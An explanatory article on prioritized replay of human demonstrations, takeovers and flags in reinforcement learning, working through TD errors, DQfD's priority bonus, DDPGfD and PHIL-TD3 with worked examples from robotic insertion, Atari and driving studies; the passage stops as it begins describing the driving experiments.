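# Prioritized replay of human-flagged experience in reinforcement learning

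## What is prioritized replay, and why apply it to experience that people have flagged?

Prioritized replay is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents store past experience and train on samples of it. Prioritized replay makes some stored experiences more likely to be selected than others, based on criteria the designer chooses, whereas plain replay gives them all the same chance. The original version, from 2015, used how wrong the agent's prediction had been. Later methods also use whether a person demonstrated the step, took control to correct it, or marked it as important.

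Human attention is scarce, and a few minutes of human help will make up only a tiny share of the experience an agent gathers over days of practising on its own. Prioritized replay can counter this by replaying the flagged experience more often. The drawbacks of this extra emphasis are less obvious and depend on how these agents learn.

### States, actions, values and errors

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a USB plug into a socket while a person watched and used a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse, to take over whenever the arm needed help. With this system, called HIL-SERL, the arm reached a 100% success rate after two and a half hours of training.

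At each moment the arm is in some *state*, which includes what its cameras show, where the gripper is, and what forces act on it. It takes an *action*, a small movement, then receives a *reward* and enters the next state. In HIL-SERL, the reward is zero until a trained classifier labels the task complete, when it becomes positive. Each step (state, action, reward, next state) is a *transition*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later reward counts for less because each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1.

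Since the reward comes only at the end, the agent needs a way to judge a movement in the middle. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ does that job. It is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from there. Q-learning, which François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count among the simplest and most popular algorithms of its class, learns these values from single transitions. It compares the current estimate with a target, namely the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The gap is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

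$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The algorithm then moves $Q(s,a)$ a small fraction of the way towards the target.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the plug hovers slightly to the left of the socket. The agent pushes down, an action it values at 0.50. The plug catches on the rim, no reward comes, and the best action from the jammed position is worth only 0.20. The target is 0.18, so the TD error is −0.32, which means pushing down was worse than the agent had estimated. The person then takes over and shifts the plug to the right. The agent had valued that movement at 0.30, and the best action from the new position is worth 0.80. The target is 0.72, so the TD error is +0.42.

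In practice, a neural network estimates the values, because no table could list every camera image. A robot's movements are also continuous, so the maximum can't be found by checking every action. HIL-SERL therefore trains two networks, a *critic* that estimates the values and an *actor* that chooses the movements. Its target uses the critic's value for a movement proposed by the actor instead of the maximum. The TD error is still the difference between the target and the current estimate.

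### The replay buffer, and learning from someone else's actions

The simplest agents use each transition for one update and then discard it. This works badly because consecutive transitions resemble one another, while most training methods assume independent samples, and because a rare but useful event is lost after a single use. A *replay buffer* helps with both problems by storing past transitions and drawing each training batch from them at random. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) used a buffer that held the latest million transitions. The baseline agents drew a batch of 32 after every four new transitions, so each transition was used eight times on average before a newer one replaced it.

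A transition in the buffer has the same form whoever chose the action, and Q-learning can use it either way. The target above uses the outcome of the action and the agent's own estimate of the best thing to do next, so it doesn't depend on what the person did next or how likely the agent was to have made the same move. When the person shifts the plug to the right, the agent therefore gets evidence about shifting right, even if its own policy would never have tried it. This is *off-policy learning*, which means learning about one policy from actions chosen by another, such as a person's or that of an older version of the agent. On-policy methods evaluate the same policy that makes the decisions, and François-Lavet and colleagues warn that they usually pick up a bias when they train from a buffer.

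Off-policy learning lets an agent use human experience, but it does not guarantee that every mixture of human and agent data will train well. The classical proof that Q-learning finds the right values applies to agents that represent states and actions discretely and try every action in every state repeatedly. A neural network that takes camera images as input meets neither condition. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes the practical difficulty: the buffer mixes transitions close to the current policy with human corrections that may be far from it, and an agent that just picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to overrate actions on which it has no data.

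### Sampling by priority

Schaul and colleagues motivated their method with a toy problem, the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent walks along a chain of states, each with one right and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the attempt, and the agent earns the reward only by choosing the right action in every state. They filled the buffer with every possible sequence of actions. A chain of 16 states produces 131,070 transitions, only one of which carries a reward. An agent that samples uniformly uses nearly all its updates on redundant failures. Training was exponentially faster with an oracle that always picked the transition the agent could learn most from.

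No real agent has the oracle, so Schaul and colleagues used the size of the TD error as a stand-in. Each transition $i$ gets a *priority*

$$p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

and the probability of drawing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole buffer. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly priorities matter. At $\alpha = 0$ every transition has the same chance; at $\alpha = 1$ the chance is proportional to the priority. Take a buffer with only three transitions: the two from the example, and one in which the arm moves through free air exactly as predicted. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the chances come out as follows.

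| Transition | TD error | Priority | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pushes down, plug jams | −0.32 | 0.33 | 33.3% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| Person shifts plug to the right | +0.42 | 0.43 | 33.3% | 51.1% | 55.8% |
| Arm moves through free air | 0 | 0.01 | 33.3% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

The small constant $\epsilon$ is needed for the third row. Without it, a transition with no error would have priority zero and would never be sampled, even if the agent's estimate for that step later became wrong.

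On Atari games, the standard test at the time, Schaul and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.6$ for this version of the method. They combined it with importance-sampling weights, which shrink the updates from transitions that are sampled too often. The stronger of their two baseline agents improved from a median score of 111% to 128% over 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play, and learned about twice as fast. These results came from one training run per game. The technique became standard, though its weaknesses have since become clearer.

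Priorities can also go stale. Recomputing a million TD errors after every update would take far too much computation, so the agent updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. Until then, the priority reflects an earlier version of the agent. A transition that had a small error when first stored may keep its low priority until the buffer discards it, even if the agent could now learn from it. Conversely, the agent may replay a high-priority transition after other updates have already taught it what that transition contains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the stale-priority problem. Schaul and colleagues gave new transitions the highest priority in the buffer, so that each would probably be replayed early, and suggested a "staleness bonus" for transitions that had gone a long time without replay.

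In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that old entries with high priorities kept dominating the samples in language-model training after they had stopped being useful, because a few updates can greatly change a large model's behaviour. On their tasks, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, ordinary prioritized replay consistently made results worse. When they multiplied each priority by a factor that decays exponentially with age, replay improved results instead. Applied without exceptions, such a rule would also lower the priority of a demonstration recorded before training began, which its designer probably doesn't want.

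The other weak point is that a large TD error may be noise. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, argue that the usual priority favours transitions with random outcomes, whose error stays high however good the value estimate becomes. The robot arm could easily have this problem. HIL-SERL's success classifiers are generally right more than 95% of the time, but a false "success" would produce a large TD error on every replay. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead prioritize transitions by an estimate of how much uncertainty further learning can remove, relative to the noise it cannot, and report better Atari scores than with the TD error.

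The TD error also doesn't record what a person thought of the step. A correction that prevented a broken connector may produce a small error and so get a low priority. Schaul and colleagues noted that priority could also depend on where a transition came from, for instance to preserve enough experience from human experts.

### Three kinds of human mark

People can mark transitions in the replay buffer in quite different ways, which affects what the agent can learn from them. Here, "human-flagged transition" means a transition marked in any of these ways.

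A *demonstration* is a recording of the person doing the task, usually made before training starts. HIL-SERL begins with 20 to 30 of them. The person chooses all the actions, and the recordings show the states that a reasonably competent operator passes through. Because a good operator seldom jams the plug, the recordings may contain little about getting it free.

In a *takeover*, or intervention, a person overrides the agent when it gets into trouble. As *BEE* (2026) describes, the robot executes the human correction instead of the policy's action, so the stored transition records the person's choice in a state that the agent's own behaviour led to. The timing of a takeover is also informative, because it shows when the person judged that the agent should not go on as before. *UniIntervene++* (2026) mentions an earlier robot system, Sirius, that treated takeovers both as labels for the correct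 action and as evidence of how much the human trusted the robot.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs in all. They trained a separate reference agent on each task and used its value estimates to score what the people did. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. People stepped in when progress stalled, after the estimated value had levelled off or dropped for several steps. Their corrections scored lower than both the reference agent's actions and full human demonstrations. The sample is small, and the scores depend on the quality of the reference agent. Still, the finding counts against assuming that every takeover means the robot's last action was wrong and the person's correction is right.

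With a *flag*, the person watches the agent, or a recording of it, and marks something without touching the controls, so the action in the stored transition is still the agent's. If an operator presses a button when the plug jams, they might mean "this was the mistake", "this is a tricky spot", or even "good, it stopped pushing". The stored transition is identical in all three cases. A flag marks a step as important, but by itself it doesn't indicate whether the step was good or what should have happened instead. If the flag only raises the transition's priority, the agent will train on that transition more often, but what it learns will still depend on the stored reward.

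Flags can carry more information when the designers fix their meaning in advance. In an experiment in *TraCeS* (2025), an annotator watched a simulated running robot and labelled a run as a violation if the robot fell over within 150 steps. This label is clearly negative, but it doesn't identify which steps caused the fall. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all three kinds of mark in a single system, with a narrower flag that the operator uses to mark states from which the robot cannot recover. Training assumes that no success follows and that every further step incurs a fixed penalty, so the value of the marked state can be calculated by adding up the penalties. This calculation depends on the flag's agreed meaning, which a button labelled only "important" lacks.

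### How human experience gets diluted

Suppose the buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions, of which 2,000 are human. Under uniform sampling, the *human share*, the fraction of the sampled training data that comes from people, is 0.2%. A batch of 256 then contains 0.512 human transitions on average, and roughly 60% of batches contain none. At ten commands a second, the rate of the robot in ReF-HIL, a person produces those 2,000 transitions in a little over three minutes, while the robot takes nearly 28 hours to produce the rest.

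Ratios of this order occur in practice. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) used between 5,574 and 75,472 human transitions per Atari game, and about a thousand times as much experience from the agent's own play. The human share can be much larger in short robot runs. In the Q-OIL pilot study, about 40,000 of some 200,000 transitions came from interventions, and uniform replay samples a fifth of the data often enough without a special mechanism. Interventions become diluted as training goes on, because the operator steps in less often while the robot keeps adding experience. Under uniform replay, the chance of drawing an intervention follows the cumulative rate at which people have intervened.

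Researchers disagree on whether human data should lose influence as the robot collects its own. Teegavarapu and colleagues give intervention transitions an extra reward during training, sample uniformly, and count on the extra influence to fade as the robot stops needing help. In ReF-HIL, Luo and colleagues draw equally from human transitions and from the full buffer so that the guidance persists as the robot's own data accumulate. The case for persistence is strongest where human help covers situations that the agent seldom reaches alone, since its own experience will not replace what it forgets.

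Designers who want a larger human share have three basic tools. A *priority bonus* adds an amount to the priority of each human-flagged transition, so that it is sampled more often. A *separate buffer with a fixed share* stores the human transitions apart and fills a set fraction of every batch from them. *Permanent retention* exempts them from overwriting. Retention alone keeps the share in the example at 0.2%, when it would otherwise fall to zero once a million newer transitions had arrived. The other two can raise the share as high as the designer likes. Filling half of each batch from those 2,000 transitions makes each of them 499 times as likely to be drawn as one of the agent's own. Each would then be drawn about once in 16 batches, and a typical step from the robot's 28 hours about once in 7,800.

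## How does deep Q-learning from demonstrations favour human data?

Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) uses two of these tools. It never overwrites the human transitions, and it adds a bonus to their priorities. It also has an imitation loss, which affects what the agent learns from a human transition rather than how often it trains on one. Hester and colleagues introduced all three together in 2017, and much of the difficulty with the algorithm is working out which of them is responsible for its results.

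The DeepMind team was thinking of systems such as data centres and vehicles, where engineers have records of an existing controller but no accurate simulator. An agent that learns on the real system has to perform acceptably from its first action. The experiments, however, used Atari games. The agent sees the last four screens in greyscale, and a neural network assigns a value to each of 18 joystick actions.

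### Training on the demonstrations alone

Before the agent plays at all, it makes 750,000 updates on batches of human transitions. Each update reduces a weighted sum of four losses:

$$J = J_1 + \lambda_n J_n + \lambda_E J_E + \lambda_{L2} J_{L2}$$

The first, $J_1$, is the squared one-step TD error, computed with double Q-learning. An ordinary target takes the maximum over the network's estimates, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Double Q-learning reduces this upward bias by using the current network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate its value. The agent refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps.

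The second, $J_n$, does the same job over ten steps. Its target is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10} \max_a Q(s_{t+10}, a)$$

Suppose the person climbs a ladder and earns points by picking up a key on the tenth move. With one-step targets, the value of those points spreads back one move at a time, over many updates. The ten-step target includes the points directly for each of the ten moves, which helps when there are only a few recordings and most steps earn nothing.

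The imitation loss is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $a_E$ is the person's action and $l$ is a margin, equal to 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Say the person jumped, and the network values jumping at 1.0, moving left at 0.9 and standing still at 0.4. Adding the margin to the two actions the person did not take gives 1.7 and 1.2. The larger is 1.7, so the loss is 0.7. The network already ranks jumping first, but the loss reaches zero only when jumping leads every alternative by at least 0.8.

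The method includes this loss because the recordings contain only the actions the person took. The network has no data on the other 17 actions in each state, so its estimates for them could be anything. Q-learning alone would take the maximum over these arbitrary estimates and propagate it to earlier states. The margin keeps the values of the unseen actions below the value of the person's action. According to Hester and colleagues, pre-training would have no effect without it. The imitation loss alone would not be enough either, because it ranks actions within a state but doesn't make the values of consecutive states agree, which the agent needs to keep learning from reward.

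The fourth loss, $J_{L2}$, penalises large network weights to limit overfitting on so little data. Hester and colleagues gave the ten-step and imitation losses a weight of 1 and the L2 penalty a weight of 0.00001.

The maximum in $J_E$ is a weakness when there are many actions, because each update lowers the value of only the action that violates the margin most. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter variant, SDQfD, that averages over all the actions that violate the margin. In the example, moving left violates it by 0.7 and standing still by 0.2, so the loss becomes 0.45 and one update lowers the values of both actions. SDQfD did considerably better than DQfD on many block-building tasks with sparse rewards.

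### How much the priority bonus changes

After pre-training, the agent starts to play, choosing a random action 1% of the time, and stores its own transitions in the same buffer as the human ones. When the buffer is full, new transitions replace the agent's oldest ones, while the demonstrations stay permanently. All four losses still apply to the demonstrations, but the imitation loss doesn't apply to the agent's own transitions, so that the agent doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

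The priorities now determine how many human transitions each batch contains. DQfD uses the formula $p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$ from ordinary prioritized replay, but sets the constant to $\epsilon_d = 1.0$ for demonstrations and $\epsilon_a = 0.001$ for the agent's transitions. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.4. The table compares a demonstration with an agent transition that has the same TD error.

| Size of TD error | Priority, agent transition | Priority, demonstration | How much more often the agent draws the demonstration |
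|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 15.8 times |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 1.1 | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 1.001 | 2.0 | 1.32 times |
| 5 | 5.001 | 6.0 | 1.08 times |

So the bonus mainly sets a minimum priority for demonstrations. It matters a great deal for those the agent already predicts well and hardly at all for surprising ones. A demonstration with no error still has a priority of 1.0, and one of the agent's own transitions needs an error of 0.999 to match it. Compared with one of the agent's own transitions with an error of 0.1, that demonstration would be drawn about a sixth as often without the bonus, but is drawn 2.5 times as often with it.

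The bonus for human steps matters most when errors are small. Hester and colleagues compressed the game rewards with a logarithm, so that 100 points become 4.6 and 25,000 points become 10.1. An unexpected reward on that scale produces an error well above 1, so the agent will replay the step often whoever took it. Errors are probably much smaller in the long stretches between rewards. The bonus dominates there, and it keeps the agent training on the walking and climbing that got the person from one reward to the next.

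It also reduces the differences in how often demonstrations are sampled. An agent transition with an error of 1 is sampled 16 times as often as one with no error, but for demonstrations the factor is only 1.32. DQfD therefore samples the human data much more uniformly than its description as prioritized replay suggests.

The human demonstrations for the game Montezuma's Revenge contain 17,949 transitions. If the buffer also holds a million of the agent's own transitions, uniform sampling gives a human share of 1.8%. The bonus would raise that share to 22% if every TD error were zero, 4.5% if every error were 0.1, and 1.9% if every error were 5. DQfD also applies importance-sampling weights, so the bonus affects the network less than these sampling frequencies imply. However, each extra draw of a demonstration applies the imitation loss again, so the bonus also implicitly increases the weight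 of that loss.

### Results on 42 Atari games

Hester and colleagues picked 42 Atari games at random and had a person play each one between three and twelve times, for up to 20 minutes at a time. Road Runner yielded the fewest transitions and Q-Bert the most. They compared DQfD with a strong Q-learning agent that had prioritized replay and ten-step returns but no demonstrations, and with an agent that learned only by imitating the recordings, without playing the games itself. They tuned the settings informally on six games, kept them fixed for all 42, and averaged each result over four trials.

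Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 games, and the latter needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the human demonstrator's best recorded score on 14 games and worst on 29. An agent trained only to imitate the demonstrations scored below the demonstrator on every game. On 11 games, DQfD achieved the highest published score of any deep reinforcement learning agent at the time.

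The scores at each agent's best, averaged over three million steps, are much less one-sided. A game-by-game count of the published table puts DQfD ahead of the agent without demonstrations on 20 games and behind on 22. A few of them show how much depends on the game:

| Game | Best human demonstration | DQfD | Q-learning without demonstrations | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
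| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Pitfall, rewards are so rare that an agent exploring at random almost never finds them, so its success depends almost entirely on the human recordings. On Private Eye, however, DQfD did no better than imitation. On Video Pinball the agent does far better without human data. DQfD has the higher mean score over all games throughout training, but the evidence that human data improves final performance comes largely from a minority of games that are hard to explore.

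Hester and colleagues also tracked the ratio of how often the agent drew demonstrations to how often uniform sampling would have drawn them. On Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, this ratio rose over time. On most other games, it settled at a nearly constant level that differed from game to game. With the buffer described above, a ratio of 10 on Montezuma's Revenge would mean that about 18% of the sampled transitions came from humans.

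"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" interprets the rise in the ratio as evidence that prioritized replay automatically finds the right amount of human data. On this account, as the agent reaches new screens of the game, the recordings of those screens become useful to it, so it replays them more. That may well happen, but the priority formula allows another explanation. Both games have very few rewards. If the agent learns to predict its own uneventful play almost perfectly, the priorities of its transitions sink towards 0.001, while those of the demonstrations cannot fall below 1.0. The ratio would then rise even if the agent had nothing left to learn from the demonstrations. Separate curves for the TD errors of human and agent transitions could show which explanation is right, but the published figure has only the ratio. "Automatically" is also a slight overstatement, because the ratio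 depends on two constants and an exponent chosen by hand.

### Did the bonus itself help?

The main comparison does not isolate the effect of any one component, because DQfD differed from the agent without demonstrations in five ways: the demonstrations, the pre-training, the imitation loss, the L2 penalty and the priority bonus. Hester and colleagues ran ablations, removing one component at a time, but only for the losses and only on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the imitation loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss lowered the starting scores nearly as much.

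On the same two games, Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with three earlier methods that use demonstrations. Replay Buffer Spiking fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start and then lets the agent's own experience overwrite them. Human Experience Replay keeps them and mixes them into every batch. ADET is nearly the same as DQfD but uses a different imitation loss. They gave all three methods prioritized replay and n-step returns to make the comparison as hard as possible for DQfD. DQfD still performed best, and Replay Buffer Spiking and Human Experience Replay, which have no imitation loss, did much worse than DQfD and ADET.

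Human Experience Replay is the most informative of these comparisons because it keeps human transitions in every batch throughout training. On these games, that was not enough when the agent learned from those transitions only through TD errors. The method also has no pre-training phase, which slightly confounds the comparison, but the run with the imitation weight set to zero supports the same conclusion.

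Replay can work without an imitation loss. In *BBQ-Networks*, which introduced Replay Buffer Spiking, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a dialogue agent to book cinema tickets, with a reward of 40 for a successful booking, −10 for a failure and −1 for each turn. An agent that explored at random never succeeded in thousands of dialogues. Q-learning began to work when they seeded the buffer with 100 dialogues from a crude rule-based program that succeeded 18.3% of the time. Even one successful dialogue could be enough, and more did not reliably help. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the seeded dialogues mostly showed the agent that a large reward existed. TD learning can probably carry the value of that reward back to the earlier turns of a short dialogue. The method is much weaker in Montezuma's Revenge, where hundreds of steps may separate one reward from the next.

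Running DQfD with $\epsilon_d$ lowered to 0.001 and everything else unchanged would isolate the effect of the bonus. There seems to be no published version of this experiment. Several later papers run similar experiments, but each changes something else as well.

In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) replaced the bonus with a fixed rule that a quarter of every batch comes from the demonstrations. Their agent, Ape-X DQfD, scored 29,384 on Montezuma's Revenge and 3,997 on Pitfall, compared with 4,638 and 57 for the original DQfD. They also dropped the pre-training, used 128 copies of the agent to collect experience, gave distant rewards more weight, and added a new loss to keep the learning stable, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the sampling rule.

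Ablations by Pohlen and colleagues on six games partly contradict Hester and colleagues' claim that the imitation loss is critical. Removing the demonstrations badly hurt the agent on games with sparse rewards, but removing the imitation loss made no significant difference. Pohlen and colleagues think this is most likely because they applied that loss only to the single best human game. The fixed quarter of human data, together with better value learning, may also have let the agent learn from TD errors what DQfD needed an imitation loss to learn. If so, the loss is critical for DQfD as Hester and colleagues built it, but may not be for algorithms with a steadier human share.

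Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a third variation in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained DQfD on a reward model learned from comparisons between short clips of play, instead of on the game score. They set the bonus to 3 and $\alpha$ to 0.5. They also scaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05, so typical TD errors were presumably far smaller than the bonus, and the floor must have been even more dominant than in the original.

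"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" reports that when the imitation loss was gradually phased out, scores rose on Enduro, a game the person had played poorly, and fell on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It doesn't say whether demonstrations kept their priority bonus during that run. If they did, the result is further evidence that replaying demonstrations often is no substitute for the imitation loss in this algorithm.

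Ibarz and colleagues also discovered a weakness by accident. They had blanked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not read the reward from it, but the blanked area in the human recordings was slightly out of line with the one in live play. This misalignment reduced the agent's score to zero on the games that depend most on demonstrations. Evidently, a neural network can fail to apply what it learns from human frames to its own, and in that case a higher share of human data will not help.

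*Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) comes closest to testing the sampling scheme directly. Its Minecraft experiments compared a DQfD buffer, a fixed human share of 10%, and a schedule that phases out the human data early in training. Minecraft players move the camera continuously, so the designers had to map human movements onto a list of discrete actions. The agent that forgot the human data did better when this mapping was crude, but the difference between forgetting and the fixed share was insignificant when the mapping was more accurate. The DQfD agents also paid attention to irrelevant blocks when they were supposed to be chopping trees, a sign of overfitting to the recordings. Keeping a minimum share of human data throughout training can therefore do harm when the stored actions are slightly wrong, and on this evidence it doesn't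 clearly help when they are right.

### The version for robots

The imitation loss in DQfD takes a maximum over all actions, which is impossible when an action is a set of joint velocities. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) applied DQfD's replay scheme to robots without the imitation loss. Their method, DDPGfD, builds on DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions.

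Its priority formula has more terms:

$$p_i = \delta_i^2 + \lambda_3 \left|\nabla_a Q(s_i,a_i)\right|^2 + \epsilon + \epsilon_D$$

The first term is the squared TD error, which indicates how much the critic can still learn from the transition. The second measures how steeply the critic's value changes as the action changes. A steep slope means that a slightly different action would have a noticeably higher value, so the actor can improve by training on the transition. The small constant $\epsilon$ is added for every transition, and $\epsilon_D$ is a bonus for demonstrations. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.3. Because the TD error is squared, this is equivalent to raising its magnitude to the power 0.6 when the other terms are negligible, which is the same strength of prioritization that Schaul and colleagues chose for Atari.

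Because the error is squared, an error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the priority, while an error of 5 adds 25. A bonus of a given size therefore matters more for well-learned transitions than it would in DQfD, and less for surprising ones. It is impossible to work out how strong the bonus was in practice because Vecerik and colleagues give no value for $\epsilon_D$.

When DDPGfD samples a demonstration, the critic learns how the person's action turned out. The actor then adjusts its own action in that state towards actions the critic now rates more highly. It isn't trained directly to copy the person's action. The agent makes 40 such updates for every step the robot takes, because robot time is far scarcer than computation.

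The tasks were four simulated insertions: a peg into a hole, a hard drive into a computer case, a springy two-pronged clip into a housing, and a flexible cable into a socket. The reward was 10 for a completed insertion and 0 otherwise. For each task a person guided a real arm by hand through 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time in all.

DDPGfD outperformed plain DDPG on all four tasks, even when DDPG received a tuned reward that rose as the part approached its target. DDPGfD did nearly as well when rewarded only for success as it did with the tuned reward. It usually learned to finish an insertion in a half to a quarter of the steps the person had needed. On the clip task one demonstration was enough, and the benefit of adding more levelled off between 50 and 100. Vecerik and colleagues found this surprising, because each demonstration contains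 just one rewarded transition. DDPGfD also learned the clip task faster on a physical arm than DDPG with the tuned reward, but that result comes from two runs, whereas each simulated curve summarises 64 trials.

This comparison is cleaner than the Atari one in one respect, because the plain DDPG agent also had prioritized replay, n-step returns and the L2 penalty, so those cannot explain the gap. That leaves the demonstrations and their priority bonus, which the comparison does not separate. The experiments do show that an imitation loss is not always necessary. A likely reason is that an insertion lasts only about 25 steps, so the single reward at the end has few steps to propagate back through, much as in the ticket-booking dialogues.

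### What became of the method

Mixing stored demonstrations with the agent's own experience lasted much better than the bonus did. A hierarchical version of DQfD won the 2019 MineRL competition, in which agents learn to play Minecraft from limited experience. According to *SEIHAI* (2021), the winner used an adaptive scheme that gradually erased poor human data from the buffer, nearly the opposite of a permanent floor on the demonstrations' priority. The leading entries that year also relied on hand-written rules for Minecraft, and the organisers tightened the conditions in 2020. *SEIHAI* lists both DQfD and DDPGfD among the methods that can hardly cope with the game's very sparse rewards.

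Other designers set the human share directly, as Pohlen and colleagues had done. R2D3, the agent in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), keeps demonstrations in a separate buffer with its own priorities, and an adjustable setting controls their share of each batch. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mixed demonstrations and the agent's own experience in proportions of 30:70, 50:50 and 70:30 and found no significant effect on learning. The demonstrations came from another agent and the scenario was simple, so the result may not apply to human data on harder tasks.

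By 2026, the robot systems with human takeovers had moved further from the original formula. ReF-HIL uses a fixed mixture, and the Q-OIL study uses uniform sampling. A designer can see the human share of a fixed mixture in the settings, but under DQfD that share depends on the TD errors of a million other transitions and changes as those errors change.

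## How can the priority reflect how good a human correction was?

A constant bonus such as DQfD's raises the priority of every human transition by the same amount. That is a reasonable simplification for demonstrations that one competent person recorded in advance. Takeovers vary much more in quality, because they are made over hours of training, often in difficult states, by whoever is at the controls. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on a task where a robot arm pushes a T-shaped object into place. The skilled operator averaged 99 steps per successful attempt, and the unskilled one averaged 125.

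Human actions can vary more in the hard parts of a task than in the easy ones. In 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, the actions were similar across recordings while the arm picked up the knot, but varied widely in states that needed precision. People also tire, and Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* that guidance varies with a person's proficiency and mental and physical state, and that poor guidance can make the agent worse.

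A correction also becomes less useful over time. Once the agent brakes for an oncoming car as the person did, replaying that transition teaches it little. Under DQfD, however, the transition's priority never drops below the bonus.

### Putting the critic's comparison into the priority

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, PHIL-TD3, which appeared in a journal in 2022, replaces the constant with a number that depends on the correction. It builds on TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions that trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in its targets, so as not to overvalue actions. When a person takes over, the buffer stores the person's action $a^H$ along with a marker. The priority of such a transition is

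$$p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon + \exp\left[Q(s_i,a_i^H) - Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right]$$

where $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the actor would now choose in the same state. The difference in brackets is the *advantage* of the human action over the agent's, and the exponential keeps the bonus positive. The agent's own transitions get only the first two terms, as in ordinary prioritized replay.

The table gives the bonus for three advantages. It also compares each human transition with an agent transition that has the same TD error, using the published settings of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$.

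| Advantage of the human action | Bonus | How much more often the agent draws it, TD error 0.1 | The same, TD error 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 1.7 times | 1.02 times |
| 0 | 1 | 4.2 times | 1.12 times |
| +2 | 7.4 | 13 times | 1.7 times |

When the advantage is zero, the critic gives both actions the same value and PHIL-TD3's bonus is exactly 1, the same as DQfD's constant. The bonus is above 1 when the critic gives the person's action a higher value than the agent's current action, and below 1 when the reverse is true. As the actor learns to copy the person, $\pi(s)$ approaches $a^H$ and the bonus moves towards 1. A correction that the agent has fully learned therefore loses most of its extra priority, but not all of it.

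The exponential makes the method sensitive to the units of reward. Dividing every reward by ten would shrink the advantages in the table to −0.2, 0 and +0.2, and the bonuses would be nearly constant at 0.82, 1 and 1.22. Multiplying the rewards by ten would raise the top bonus to about 485 million, and a few corrections would dominate replay. The formula has no scaling factor inside the exponential to compensate. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, success earns 10 and a collision costs 10, so an advantage of 2 is plausible.

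The bonus can become outdated between replays, like any other priority. It also lags slightly behind the critic because the agent computes the advantage with a slowly updated copy of the critic to keep the bonus stable.

As in DQfD, replaying a human transition more often also applies an imitation loss more often. Here that loss is the squared distance between the actor's action and the person's. The actor has no other loss on these transitions, so giving a correction a high priority pulls the actor towards copying the person's action, whether or not it was good.

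### What the driving experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested PHIL-TD3 on two tasks in the CARLA driving simulator. In the left-turn task, the agent controls the accelerator and brake of a car that has to turn out of a side road without traffic lights into traffic that doesn't yield. In the congestion task, it steers a car that other vehicles have boxed in on a highway, while a separate controller sets the speed. The agent sees two consecutive bird's-eye images and acts every 0.1 seconds.

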